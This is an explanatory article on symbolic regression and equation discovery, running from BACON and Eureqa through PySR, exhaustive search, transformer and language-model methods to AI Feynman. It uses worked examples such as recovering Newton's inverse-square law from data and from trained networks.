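# Symbolic regression and equation discovery: recovering laws from data and from trained models

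## Formulas, dynamical systems and trained networks

Symbolic regression fits data by searching over formulas as well as the numbers inside them. Ordinary regression starts with a form chosen by a person, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best values of a and b. Symbolic regression looks for a short combination of arithmetic operations, functions such as sine, measured variables and constants that fits the data. Equation discovery is a broader term that also covers searches for differential equations and for quantities that stay constant while a system moves. Scientists developed these methods for measurements of physical systems, and now also apply them to trained neural networks, hoping to find a short formula that describes what a network has learned.

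In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, for example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict each planet's next position. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and gave those outputs, along with the true masses and distances, to PySR, a symbolic regression program. By Newton's law the force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With the masses fixed, F ∝ 1/r², so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. PySR did not return this law, and researchers dispute why. If it had, the result might have supported three claims, each needing different evidence.

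One is a claim about the world, that gravity weakens as 1/r². Astronomers can check it against measured orbits without examining the network.

Another claim is that the forces the network outputs match 1/r². A researcher checks this by feeding in more orbits and comparing the network's forces with the formula's. The claim can be false even though the law of gravity is true, because the network may output inaccurate forces. It can also be true of a network whose outputs don't match the real forces, and the formula then describes the network accurately but not the physical system.

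The strongest claim is that the network internally computes r, squares it and divides by the result. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because a network that stored a long table of distances and forces and interpolated between the entries would produce nearly the same numbers over the range of the table, and PySR could return the same formula for it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that a network could predict an orbit by fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have, or by computing the force from the latest positions and stepping forward, as Newton would. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the model's, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the steps the model computes.

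### Formulas as trees

A program that searches over formulas has to store them in a form it can take apart and rearrange. The usual form is an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. In the tree for 1/(r·r), division is at the top. Its left branch ends in the constant 1, and its right branch leads to a multiplication with an r on each of its two branches.

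A simple measure of complexity is the number of nodes, which is 5 for this tree. This number depends on how a function is written. For example, (x + 1)·(x + 1) has seven nodes and x·x + 2·x + 1 has nine, though the two are equal for every x. Other measures count terms, or give more weight to a sine than to a plus sign.

Longer formulas can nearly always fit a little better, so a search has to trade accuracy against complexity. Suppose the data are three exact forces, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, at distances 1, 2 and 4. Four candidate formulas, with their constants fitted to these data, score as follows.

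| Candidate | Nodes | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0.49 |
| k/r | 3 | 0.075 |
| a − b·r | 5 | 0.12 |
| 1/(r·r) | 5 | 0 |

The straight line a − b·r is eliminated because k/r is both simpler and more accurate. The other three make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts. With noisy data, the front usually extends past the true law to longer formulas that gain a little accuracy by fitting the noise. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, observed that the front tends to have a "cliff", a level of complexity at which accuracy jumps and after which it barely improves. In all their experiments, the formula at the cliff was an exact law. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it comes from systems whose laws were already known.

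### Systems that change over time

Many of these laws describe dynamical systems, which change over time by a fixed rule. The state of such a system is the list of numbers from which the rule determines what happens next. For a mass on a spring, the state is the position x and the velocity v. Position alone is not enough, because the mass passes the same point in both directions. Vafa and colleagues defined the state of their simulated planets as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A trajectory is the path the state follows through time.

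A differential equation gives the rule as a rate of change. For the spring, the equations are dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x, where ω sets how fast the mass oscillates. Velocity changes the position, and the spring pulls back harder the further the mass has moved. For a planet circling a fixed sun of mass M, the equation is d²**r**/dt² = −GM**r**/|**r**|³, where **r** is the arrow from sun to planet. This is an inverse-square law despite the cube, because the **r** in the numerator has length |**r**| and cancels one of the three powers.

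A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant along each trajectory. For the spring, one example is the energy per unit of mass, ½v² + ½ω²x². Its rate of change is v·(−ω²x) + ω²x·v, which is zero. Different trajectories may have different energies. A program that searched only for constant quantities would find endless trivial expressions, such as Schmidt and Lipson's example sin²(x₁) + cos²(x₁), which equals 1 whatever the system does.

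### Inside a trained network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a simple layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to that sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 0.5x − y + 1) has an activation of 1 when x = 2 and y = 1. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer's outputs are close to the desired ones, but nobody chooses what the activations in between should represent.

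To look for a quantity among them, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, record its activations on many inputs, and fit one weighted sum of those activations to the quantity they have in mind, such as r. They usually report the fit as R², which compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

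If the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the probe predicts 1.1, 1.9, 3.2, 3.8 and 5.0, the squared errors add up to 0.10 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 0.10/10 = 0.99. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. The score needed depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues obtained about 0.86 when they probed the learned input vectors of Vafa and colleagues' network for planetary coordinates, which was low enough that a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points.

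All such scores depend on the test data. Researchers usually test on held-out data from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions that were absent from training, and it can expose a formula that works only under conditions like those in training. Schmidt and Lipson's program produced such a formula for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Given only recordings of fast, chaotic swinging, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which holds approximately when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters but fails on slow swings. Once they added recordings of gentle motion, the program found the exact energy law after several hours.

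Three further terms need fixed meanings.

A quantity is **present** in a network when a simple readout, such as a linear probe, can recover it from the activations. For example, the distance r is present if the same weighted sum of activations gives r across many orbits.

**Recoverability** is whether, or how often, a procedure with specified data and settings returns the target law or an equivalent form of it. A close numerical fit alone is not enough. For example, a search on the same network's outputs might return 1/r² if division is allowed and a different formula if it is not.

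A network **uses** a quantity when its output depends on its internal value of that quantity. An experimenter can show this by changing the value. If a network uses r to compute an inverse-square force, changing its internal value of r from 1 to 2 should cut its force output to a quarter.

### From BACON to Eureqa

The best-known early programs for finding laws in data were the BACON series, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues built from the late 1970s. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that their task would now be called equation discovery or symbolic regression. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the method's three core rules. If two quantities rise together, the program forms their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it forms their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that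 the quantity is always constant.

Suppose three planets orbit at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun, with periods P of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the BACON program computes D/P, which is 1, 0.5 and 0.33. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these too and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets, as Kepler's third law predicts. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) also reported versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law.

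Those three planets were fictional, and BACON's creators admitted that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly, as Heeffer recounts in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. Heeffer also objects that people revealed much of the law to the program by choosing its inputs. For the law of refraction, one version of BACON received the sines of the angles instead of the angles. The historical data would have led to a different formula. When Heeffer fitted polynomials to the refraction tables in Ptolemy's *Optics*, the standard authority for centuries, quadratic formulas matched them perfectly, probably because Ptolemy built the tables by an arithmetical custom in which each step is half a degree smaller than the one before. A program could therefore have recovered a formula that fit the tables without error but described how someone filled them in rather than how light bends.

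BACON's rules also limited it to laws it could build step by step from ratios, products and straight lines. John Koza's genetic programming instead breeds formulas, represented as trees. Langdon's bibliography of the field lists symbolic regression and "empirical discovery" among the examples in Koza's 1990 report. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page from Koza's company, follows a toy run whose target is x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1. The program begins with four random trees, equivalent to x + 1, x² + 1, 2 and x, and scores each by the area between its curve and the target's. The best is x + 1, with an area of 0.67. The program then swaps branches between good trees. When the branch x + 1 replaces the first x in x·x + 1, the result is (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals the target. The page acknowledges that success after one generation is contrived. Real runs use thousands or millions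 of formulas.

Schmidt and Lipson applied this kind of search to recordings of real devices: oscillators on an air track, a pendulum and a double pendulum. To exclude expressions that are constant whatever the data, they scored each candidate on whether it predicted how one variable changes relative to another. If f(x, y) stays constant along a trajectory, then dx/dy must equal −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x), and the program can compare that ratio with Δx/Δy in the data. A trivial constant such as sin²(x) + cos²(x) gives no prediction because both derivatives are zero. Given only a pendulum's positions, the search found the equation of the circle on which the pendulum moves. When the data included velocities, it found energy laws, and when they included accelerations, it found Newton's second law for the oscillator and the single pendulum. The double pendulum search took about 30 hours on 32 processor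 cores. Each search produced a shortlist of about ten equations, and Schmidt and Lipson picked the final one by hand.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the algorithm had found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012) disagreed in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that, for systems with more than two variables, the published score is the same for every candidate formula, and inferred that Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different one. The score they thought most likely has physics built in. Depending on a choice of sign, it encodes either a consequence of Hamilton's equations (a standard formulation of mechanics) or a form of Newton's second law. The objection is fairly weak for a single moving part, because the Hamiltonian version then requires only that f stay constant. It is stronger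 for several parts, because the score then requires the contributions of one position and its velocity to cancel on their own, which conservation alone does not guarantee.

The dispute had little effect on the software, which Schmidt and Lipson released as a free download called Eureqa in November 2009. A company called Nutonian later sold it, and DataRobot bought Nutonian in 2017.

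## Searching the space of formulas

Searches like Schmidt and Lipson's take hours because the number of possible formulas grows very fast with their length. Suppose a formula may contain only the variable x, a constant c, addition and multiplication. There are eight possible trees with one operation, from x + x to c·c, and more than a million with six.

| Operations | Nodes | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|
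| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 640 |
| 4 | 9 | 7,168 |
| 5 | 11 | 86,016 |
| 6 | 13 | 1,081,344 |

Allowing subtraction and division as well multiplies the last figure by 64, to about 69 million.

Many of these trees are duplicates. x + c and c + x are the same function, and c + c is just another constant. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, counted the formulas of up to ten nodes that they could build from a variable, free constants, the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals and powers. They found 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct functions. That is few enough to fit every one to the data, which guarantees finding the best one as long as the constants are fitted well. But their first version handled only one variable, so it could not find Newton's law of gravitation, which has nine nodes but three variables (the two masses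 and the distance).

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proved that no algorithm can find the best formula quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to decide whether you can reach a target total by adding given whole numbers, using each as often as you like.

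A program that always found the best formula could also solve the adding problem, which is to decide whether given numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up to a target. For example, to check whether 6, 9 and 20 can make 44, we can give the program a dataset with a single row, where x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44, and allow only addition. The formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ fits exactly. If the target is 43, no formula fits exactly, because no combination of the three numbers adds up to 43. Allowing free constants doesn't make the problem easier, since adding a second row of all zeros forces the constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, also concluded that symbolic regression is NP-hard, but they started from a different hard problem, about connecting points in a graph.

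The theorem helps explain why practical programs either restrict the formulas they consider or give up the guarantee of finding the best one. It doesn't show that physical laws are hard to find, because it is about worst cases, and a dataset with one row is very different from a set of measured orbits.

### How PySR works

PySR, the program that Vafa and colleagues ran on their network's forces, offers no such guarantee. Miles Cranmer wrote it, and it is a modern form of Koza's genetic programming. According to PySR's *API Reference*, it keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each by default. To make a new formula, it draws 15 at random from one population and nearly always picks the most accurate, after penalizing formulas whose size is already common. The penalty helps short formulas compete with long ones. PySR then changes a copy of the chosen formula, and the copy replaces the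 oldest formula in the population.

About half of the default mutations rotate part of the tree, which changes the order of operations. For example, (x + c)·r can become x + c·r. Roughly 30% add a node and 10% delete one, and the rest make other changes, such as swapping an operator or slightly changing a constant. Crossover, which swaps branches between two formulas, makes up less than 3% of the steps.

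PySR also simplifies formulas with a few basic rules, such as replacing 2 + 3 with 5, and fits their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. Without this fitting, the search might discard a formula that has the right structure but the wrong constants. For example, if the data come from sin(5x), the candidate sin(2x) has a large error even though only its constant is wrong.

At the end of each iteration, some formulas move between populations. PySR also keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity and puts copies of these back into the populations. A default run has 100 iterations and makes a few million mutations. When the run ends, PySR takes the Pareto front from the stored formulas.

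PySR then gives each formula on the front a score, which compares it with the next simpler one:

score = ln(old loss / new loss) / (new complexity − old complexity).

The loss is the mean squared error unless the user chooses another measure. If the loss falls from 0.1 at complexity 5 to 0.001 at complexity 7, the score is ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. The score is a numerical version of Schmidt and Lipson's "cliff". The made-up front below contains this step.

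| Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | – |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 2.30 |
| 15 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.00045 | 0.03 |

PySR has three rules for choosing one formula, and they give different answers here. The "score" rule picks complexity 7. The "accuracy" rule picks 19, which has the lowest loss. The default rule, called "best", takes the highest score among formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest. That limit is 0.000675, which excludes the seven-node formula, so the rule picks 15. If the seven-node formula is the true law and its remaining loss is noise, the default returns the wrong formula even though the search found the right one. Users can avoid this by reading the whole front, but then the choice is a matter of judgement.

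Bartlett and colleagues object that the score has little basis in information theory. They prefer minimum description length, which picks the formula that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting the formula itself, its constants to the precision they need, and the remaining errors. But even a better rule needs informative data. When they applied theirs to measurements of the universe's expansion, about 40 functions ranked above the Friedmann equation, the standard one in cosmology.

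### How much a genetic search misses

With an exhaustive list of formulas, researchers can also check genetic programming against the true best answer. Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, did this with data on friction in rough pipes and acceleration in galaxies. They listed about 1.08 million distinct formulas of up to 12 nodes and fitted them all. Then they ran a simple genetic program 50 times on each dataset, with up to 25,000 formulas per run.

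No run found the best formula. For the pipes, the lowest possible error at 12 nodes was 0.00146, and the best run reached 0.00201. Only 10–20% of the formulas the program tried there were new, and about half of them simplified to a constant. Operon, a much more advanced genetic program, reached 0.00168 but also missed the best formula.

A random search through the list of distinct formulas needed only about a tenth as many tries as the genetic program. That comparison favors random search, because it leaves out the computing time needed to make the list and fit the constants. For the galaxy data, the fitting alone took about five days on 320 processor cores. The short length limit may also have put the genetic program at a disadvantage. When Kronberger and colleagues allowed 20 nodes, the genetic program found formulas for the pipes with lower errors than any 12-node formula. They did not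 test PySR. Still, the result is worrying for anyone looking for a law, because a genetic search can find a good long formula and miss a better short one.

### Neural networks that write formulas

A genetic search starts from scratch on each new dataset. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can instead learn from millions of made-up examples, each pairing a formula with data generated from it. Given new data, the network writes a formula symbol by symbol. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) describes two designs. NeSymReS writes a skeleton such as c₁·sin(x) + c₂, and an optimiser fills in the constants. E2E writes the constants too, and an optimiser can refine them.

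This is fast once training is done, but it assumes that the unknown law resembles the training formulas. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models, which did well on problems like those in training and consistently worse on others. In *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (Radwan, Kronberger and Winkler, 2024), Operon beat E2E on engineering data new to the field's benchmarks.

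Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train a network only on the dataset being fitted. In Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR), a recurrent network writes each formula as a tree from the top down, so 1/(r·r) becomes ÷, 1, ×, r, r. Formulas that fit well get a higher reward, and training makes their symbols more likely next time. DSR needs no example formulas, but it works only if partly right formulas get better rewards than wrong ones. A later system, uDSR, combines DSR with a transformer, genetic programming and AI Feynman's method of breaking a problem into simpler parts.

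### Networks that are formulas

Another method is to build a network whose units are mathematical operations. In EQL, an early example, one unit might compute a sine and another a product. Training adjusts the weights between units while a penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and the remaining connections define a formula. Because the weights vary smoothly, the program can follow the slope of the error instead of trying one tree after another, but someone still has to choose the units.

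Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, made the functions themselves adjustable. One of their two kinds of unit computes

J(z) = (e^(q·L(z)) − 1)/q, where L(z) = ln(1 + βz)/β and q = α + iω.

Here z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, i is the square root of −1, and training determines α, ω and β. As β approaches zero, L(z) approaches z. If ω is also zero, the unit computes (e^(αz) − 1)/α, an exponential. If α is zero instead, the real part of the unit's output is sin(ωz)/ω. Other settings give damped oscillations, power laws and logarithms, so training can move continuously between these forms, whereas PySR would have to swap operators. The other kind of unit computes a ratio of polynomials, P(z)/(1 + Q(z)²), whose denominator is never zero.

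The trained network is already an exact formula, but usually a very long one. A separate step replaces its units with familiar functions, refits the constants, and keeps each replacement only if the error stays within a fixed bound. In one case, this reduced a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants to 0.796·e^(z₂)·sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of a few inputs.

On 130 problems from SRBench, a standard benchmark, the version with polynomial ratios reached an R² above 0.999 on 97% of the noise-free problems, compared with 88% for the best earlier published method. At the highest noise level, its lead narrowed to 70% against 68% for Operon. These figures measure how well the formulas fit the data. In a separate test of recovery, Gao and colleagues recovered the original formula in 96 of 104 cases where the replacement step had the functions it needed. In 34 other cases, the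 target contained two special functions missing from the step's list, and the method recovered none of the formulas, although its approximations were very accurate.

The result of 96 out of 104 may not carry over to other laws, because two of the three types of target were (a + bu)/(1 + cv²) and e^(−a(u+1))·sin(bv + c), which are close to what the units already compute. The speed advantage is clearer. With a million rows of data, MorphingNet's training took a median of 4.5 minutes on three graphics processors, compared with 11.8 hours for Operon on four processor threads. Part of that gap comes from the hardware, but genetic programs are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors because every tree has a different shape.

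### Language models as proposers and agents

Language models bring knowledge of science to the search. In LLM-SR, a model proposes formulas as short pieces of code with placeholders for the constants, an optimiser fits the constants, and an evolutionary loop builds on the best results. The approach assumes that the model's training data about a field is a good guide to the unknown law. If the law is famous, the model may return a memorised answer.

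Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, gave the model more freedom by letting it write code to inspect the data, study the errors of its last formula and test a new one. It works in up to 40 rounds of up to 25 turns each, starting each new round with its best formulas so far. The system then submits the formula with the lowest error, regardless of its length.

They tested it on 129 problems that combine known scientific terms with invented ones, so that a model can't simply recall the answer. A method passed a problem if its predictions were within 1% of the true values, ignoring the worst 5% of test points. The language-model results in this table are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

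| Method | How it searches | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| DSR | reinforcement learning | 0% |
| E2E | transformer | 0.3% |
| NeSymReS | transformer | 3.1% |
| LLM-SR | language model proposes | 28.2% |
| uDSR | combination | 29.5% |
| PySR | genetic programming | 29.5% |
| SR-Scientist | language-model agent | 63.6% |

With four other models, SR-Scientist passed 32–49% and LLM-SR 25–41%. All five were open models from 2025, so agents built on current models would probably do better. PySR might also do better with more time, since Xia and colleagues limited it to 100,000 candidates per problem, far fewer than a default run tries. Passing again depends on fit, so a formula with the wrong structure can pass.

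In *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by fine-tuning a language model on about 148,000 generated equations, rewarding it for matching the structure of the true formula as well as for fitting the data. The structural reward requires knowing the true formula, so it can't be used on a new dataset, where the model has to rely on fit and the patterns it learned in training.

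### Choices made before the search

Each of these methods can return only formulas that its symbols can express. The three exact forces in the previous section were 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 at distances 1, 2 and 4. A search that allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication cannot produce 1/(r·r), but it can produce 0.21875r² − 1.40625r + 2.1875, which also fits all three points exactly. At r = 3, this formula gives −0.0625, which wrongly makes gravity repulsive, while the true force is about 0.11.

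The same thing happens in real searches. Gao and colleagues describe an equation for pipe friction whose exact solution requires the Lambert W function, which few people would think to include. A genetic program without it returned approximations made of logarithms. Such a result can be useful to an engineer, but no one could tell from its accuracy that a function was missing.

Even when the symbols can express the law, they affect how simple it looks. *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) gives an extreme case. The operation eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln(y) and the number 1 are enough to build every function on a scientific calculator. In this notation, eˣ is eml(x, 1), which has three nodes, but ln(x) is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), which has seven. In a set that includes both functions as operators, each takes two nodes. A search that favours short formulas would therefore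 prefer eˣ to ln(x) in the eml notation but treat them as equally simple in the other set.

Counting nodes is only one way to measure complexity. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) calls the definition of complexity "largely arbitrary" and notes that some programs use the depth of the tree, or how nonlinear the function is. PySR counts each node as 1 by default, but users can change these weights. Suppose one of the two nodes added at the cliff in the earlier example is a sine, and the user gives it a weight of 5. The complexity then rises from 5 to 11 instead of to 7, and the score drops from 2.3 to 0.77 with no change in the data.

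These choices act as prior assumptions about the answer, though physicists often have good reasons for them, such as expecting a sine in something that oscillates. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), which applies exhaustive search to theories of the early universe, recommends repeating the search with different sets of operators and comparing the Pareto fronts. A formula that appears on only one front may be there because of the operators chosen.

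## AI Feynman: breaking a formula into simpler parts

The number of candidate formulas grows so fast with length that splitting a formula in two can save more time than speeding up the search. The program in *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) finds such splits by looking for properties that physical laws often have and arbitrary formulas usually lack. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their positions only through the differences between their coordinates, and their masses enter as a separate factor. When the program detects such a property, it rewrites the data as one or two smaller problems and starts again on each.

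### Units, polynomials and brute force

The program begins with dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that both sides of a law must have the same units. It lists each variable's units as powers of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt. Force, for example, is (1, −2, 1, 0, 0), since a newton is 1 kg·m/s². If the lists for the inputs form the columns of a matrix M, and **b** is the list for the output, the program solves two equations:

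M**p** = **b** and M**u** = 0.

Raising each input to its power in the solution **p** and multiplying the results gives a product with the output's units. Doing the same with each independent solution **u** gives a product with no units. The program divides the output by the first product and uses the unitless products as its new inputs. The new problem involves only pure numbers and usually has fewer variables.

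Dimensional analysis almost fully determines the formula for the energy of a raised weight, E = mgz. The only product of powers of m, g and z with units of energy is mgz, so E must be a constant times mgz. Fitting the data gives a constant of 1. About a quarter of the 100 equations in Udrescu and Tegmark's main test needed only these two steps.

The program then tries polynomials of up to degree 4, finding their coefficients by solving a set of linear equations. If none fits, it tries every formula in order of length, a brute-force search that AI Poincaré later used for conserved quantities. It also repeats both steps after transforming the output. For example, squaring the distance √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²) turns it into a polynomial.

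Among formulas that fit closely enough, the brute-force search picks the one with the smallest description length in bits:

DL = log₂N + λ·log₂[max(1, ε/10⁻¹⁵)].

Here N is the formula's position in the list of all formulas tried, ε is its root-mean-square error and λ is the square root of the number of data points. With 10,000 points, halving the error removes 100 bits, while doubling N adds one bit.

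### Testing a fitted network for structure

Brute-force search would take longer than the age of the universe on many equations, so AI Feynman looks for ways to split them into simpler parts. To check whether a function depends on x₁ and x₂ only through their difference, we can add the same amount to both and see whether the output changes. But a table of data rarely contains the shifted point, so the program trains a neural network on the data and uses it to estimate the output at the points missing from the table.

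If f is the function that the network has learned, the main tests are as follows.

| Property | Test | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| Translation symmetry | f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a, …) = f(x₁, x₂, …) | replaces both inputs with x₂ − x₁ |
| Scaling symmetry | f(a·x₁, a·x₂, …) = f(x₁, x₂, …) | replaces both inputs with x₂/x₁ |
| Additive separability | f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂) | solves for two terms |
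| Multiplicative separability | f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂)·f(c₁, x₂)/f(c₁, c₂) | solves for two factors |

The constants c₁ and c₂ are the average values of the inputs. Because the network is never exact, the program accepts a symmetry if the typical mismatch is less than 7 times the network's error on held-out data, and separability if it is less than 10 times that error. Similar tests check whether two inputs enter only as a sum or a product.

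For f(m, r) = m/r², the true value at m = 3 and r = 1 is 3. With 2 as the constant that replaces m or r, the multiplicative test also gives f(3, 2)·f(2, 1)/f(2, 2) = 0.75 × 2/0.5 = 3. For f(m, r) = m + r, the true value at the same point is 4, but the multiplicative test gives 5 × 3/4 = 3.75, so m and r are not separate factors. The additive test gives the correct value, 5 + 3 − 4 = 4.

When a function separates, the program solves one part, removes it from the data by division or subtraction, and solves what is left. Each smaller problem goes back to the start of the program, which may split it again.

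Another step sets two inputs equal. The bell curve e^(−θ²/2σ²)/√(2πσ²) is hard to find all at once, but when θ = σ the exponential becomes a constant and the program can find the simpler formula that remains. Dividing the original data by that formula leaves an exponential, which is easy to find after taking the logarithm.

### Newton's law with nine variables

Udrescu and Tegmark illustrate the whole process with Newton's law in coordinates:

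F = Gm₁m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²).

The program treats G as a variable, so there are nine inputs: G, two masses and six coordinates.

1. Gm₁²/x₁² has the units of force, so the program divides F by it. Six pure numbers remain as inputs: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The unknown function is now a/((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²).
2. The network's outputs stay the same when c and d increase together, and likewise for e and f. The program replaces these four inputs with g = c − d and h = e − f. The x-coordinates need no such step, because x₁ has become the unit of length.
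3. The multiplicative test separates a from b, g and h. The two factors are a and 1/((b − 1)² + g² + h²).
4. The first factor is already a polynomial. The second becomes one when the program inverts it: b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h².

Multiplying the factors and restoring the units gives Newton's law. The run took about 100 minutes and needed a million data points. Without dimensional analysis, the program still found the law but had to use the network six times: three to find the coordinate differences, two to group G with the masses, and one to separate that group from the rest.

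### Results on the Feynman equations

To test the program, Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, favouring complex ones but leaving out any with derivatives or integrals. For each equation, they generated 100,000 rows of data, with most inputs sampled uniformly between 1 and 5. They gave AI Feynman and Eureqa up to two hours of processor time per equation. AI Feynman recovered all 100 and Eureqa recovered 71, though the paper's closing summary lists 68 for Eureqa.

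But they had tuned AI Feynman on these 100 equations, which they describe as a training set. After fixing the settings, they chose 20 harder equations from more advanced textbooks. AI Feynman recovered 18 of them (90%) and Eureqa recovered 3 (15%). This is better evidence, although a later paper on version 2.0 lists the first version's score as 85%.

Only seven of AI Feynman's 100 solutions in the main test used the neural network, compared with seven of its 18 solutions on the harder set. Without dimensional analysis, AI Feynman relied on the network much more and still recovered 93 of the 100 formulas in the main test.

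The network's accuracy was also a weak point. One of the two harder equations that AI Feynman missed gives the power of gravitational waves from two orbiting bodies. Dimensional analysis reduced it to −32a²(1 + a)/(5b⁵), which is a function of a times a function of b. But b⁵ varies so widely that the network's errors were too large for the test to detect this separation. A brute-force search would have taken about two years.

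Udrescu and Tegmark also added random noise to the output and increased it tenfold at a time until the program failed. The program recovered most equations with noise at 0.01% of the output's typical size, and about 40 with noise at 1%. It recovered Newton's law only with noise up to 0.001%.

### What version 2.0 added

The first version relied on fixed error limits, so noise or a poorly fitted network could lead it to reject the right formula. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these limits with a Pareto front of complexity and error, both measured in bits.

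A formula with k symbols of n different kinds takes k·log₂n bits to describe, plus log₂(1 + |a|) bits for each whole number a. The classical formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, has six symbols of four kinds and the number 2, so it takes 6·log₂4 + log₂3, or about 13.6 bits. An error of size ε takes ½·log₂(1 + (ε/2⁻³⁰)²) bits. A thousandfold larger error adds only about 10 bits, whereas its square would grow a millionfold, so a few bad data points have little effect.

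The program now finds a front for each smaller problem, combines these fronts, and prunes the result to a single front. For data on kinetic energy, the final front had four formulas, including mv²/2, Einstein's exact mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) and, between these two, the unfamiliar approximation mc²(1/cos(v/c) − 1).

**Modularity from gradients.** The first version could detect a pair of inputs only if they were added, subtracted, multiplied or divided. Version 2.0 detects more general groups from the network's gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. Suppose f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), z), so that x and y matter only through some function h. By the chain rule,

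(∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) = (∂g/∂h)·(∂h/∂x, ∂h/∂y).

If f(x, y, z) depends on x and y only through some function h(x, y), changing z can stretch or reverse the gradient (∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) but cannot turn it to a new angle. AI Feynman tests for this by holding x and y fixed, varying z and checking the gradient's direction. For f = (x² + y²)·z, the gradient is (2xz, 2yz), which always lies along the line through the origin and (x, y). For f = xz + y, it is (z, 1), which turns as z changes. The test can show that h exists before the program knows its formula.

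If f depends on all its inputs through a single h, the whole gradient must be parallel to that of h, so the program can search for an h that satisfies this. A related test looks for functions of the form F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)). For these,

(∂f/∂x₁)/(∂f/∂x₂) = g′(x₁)/h′(x₂),

so the program checks whether this ratio is multiplicatively separable.

Adding velocities in special relativity is an example of this simplification. In units where the speed of light is 1, two velocities combine as (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂). Given data for four velocities, the program found that the first two affect the result only through this combination and replaced them with one variable. It then did the same with the third velocity, which left a two-variable problem for brute-force search.

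**Rejecting candidates early.** Most formulas in a brute-force search are so bad that a few data points are enough to rule them out. Version 2.0 checks each candidate on one random point at a time and computes

z = √m·(d − d\*)/σ\*,

where d is the candidate's average error in bits over the first m points, and d\* and σ\* are the average and standard deviation for the best formula so far. It rejects the candidate when z exceeds 10. For example, if d\* is 5 and σ\* is 2, a candidate that averages 20 bits over two points has z ≈ 10.6 and is out.

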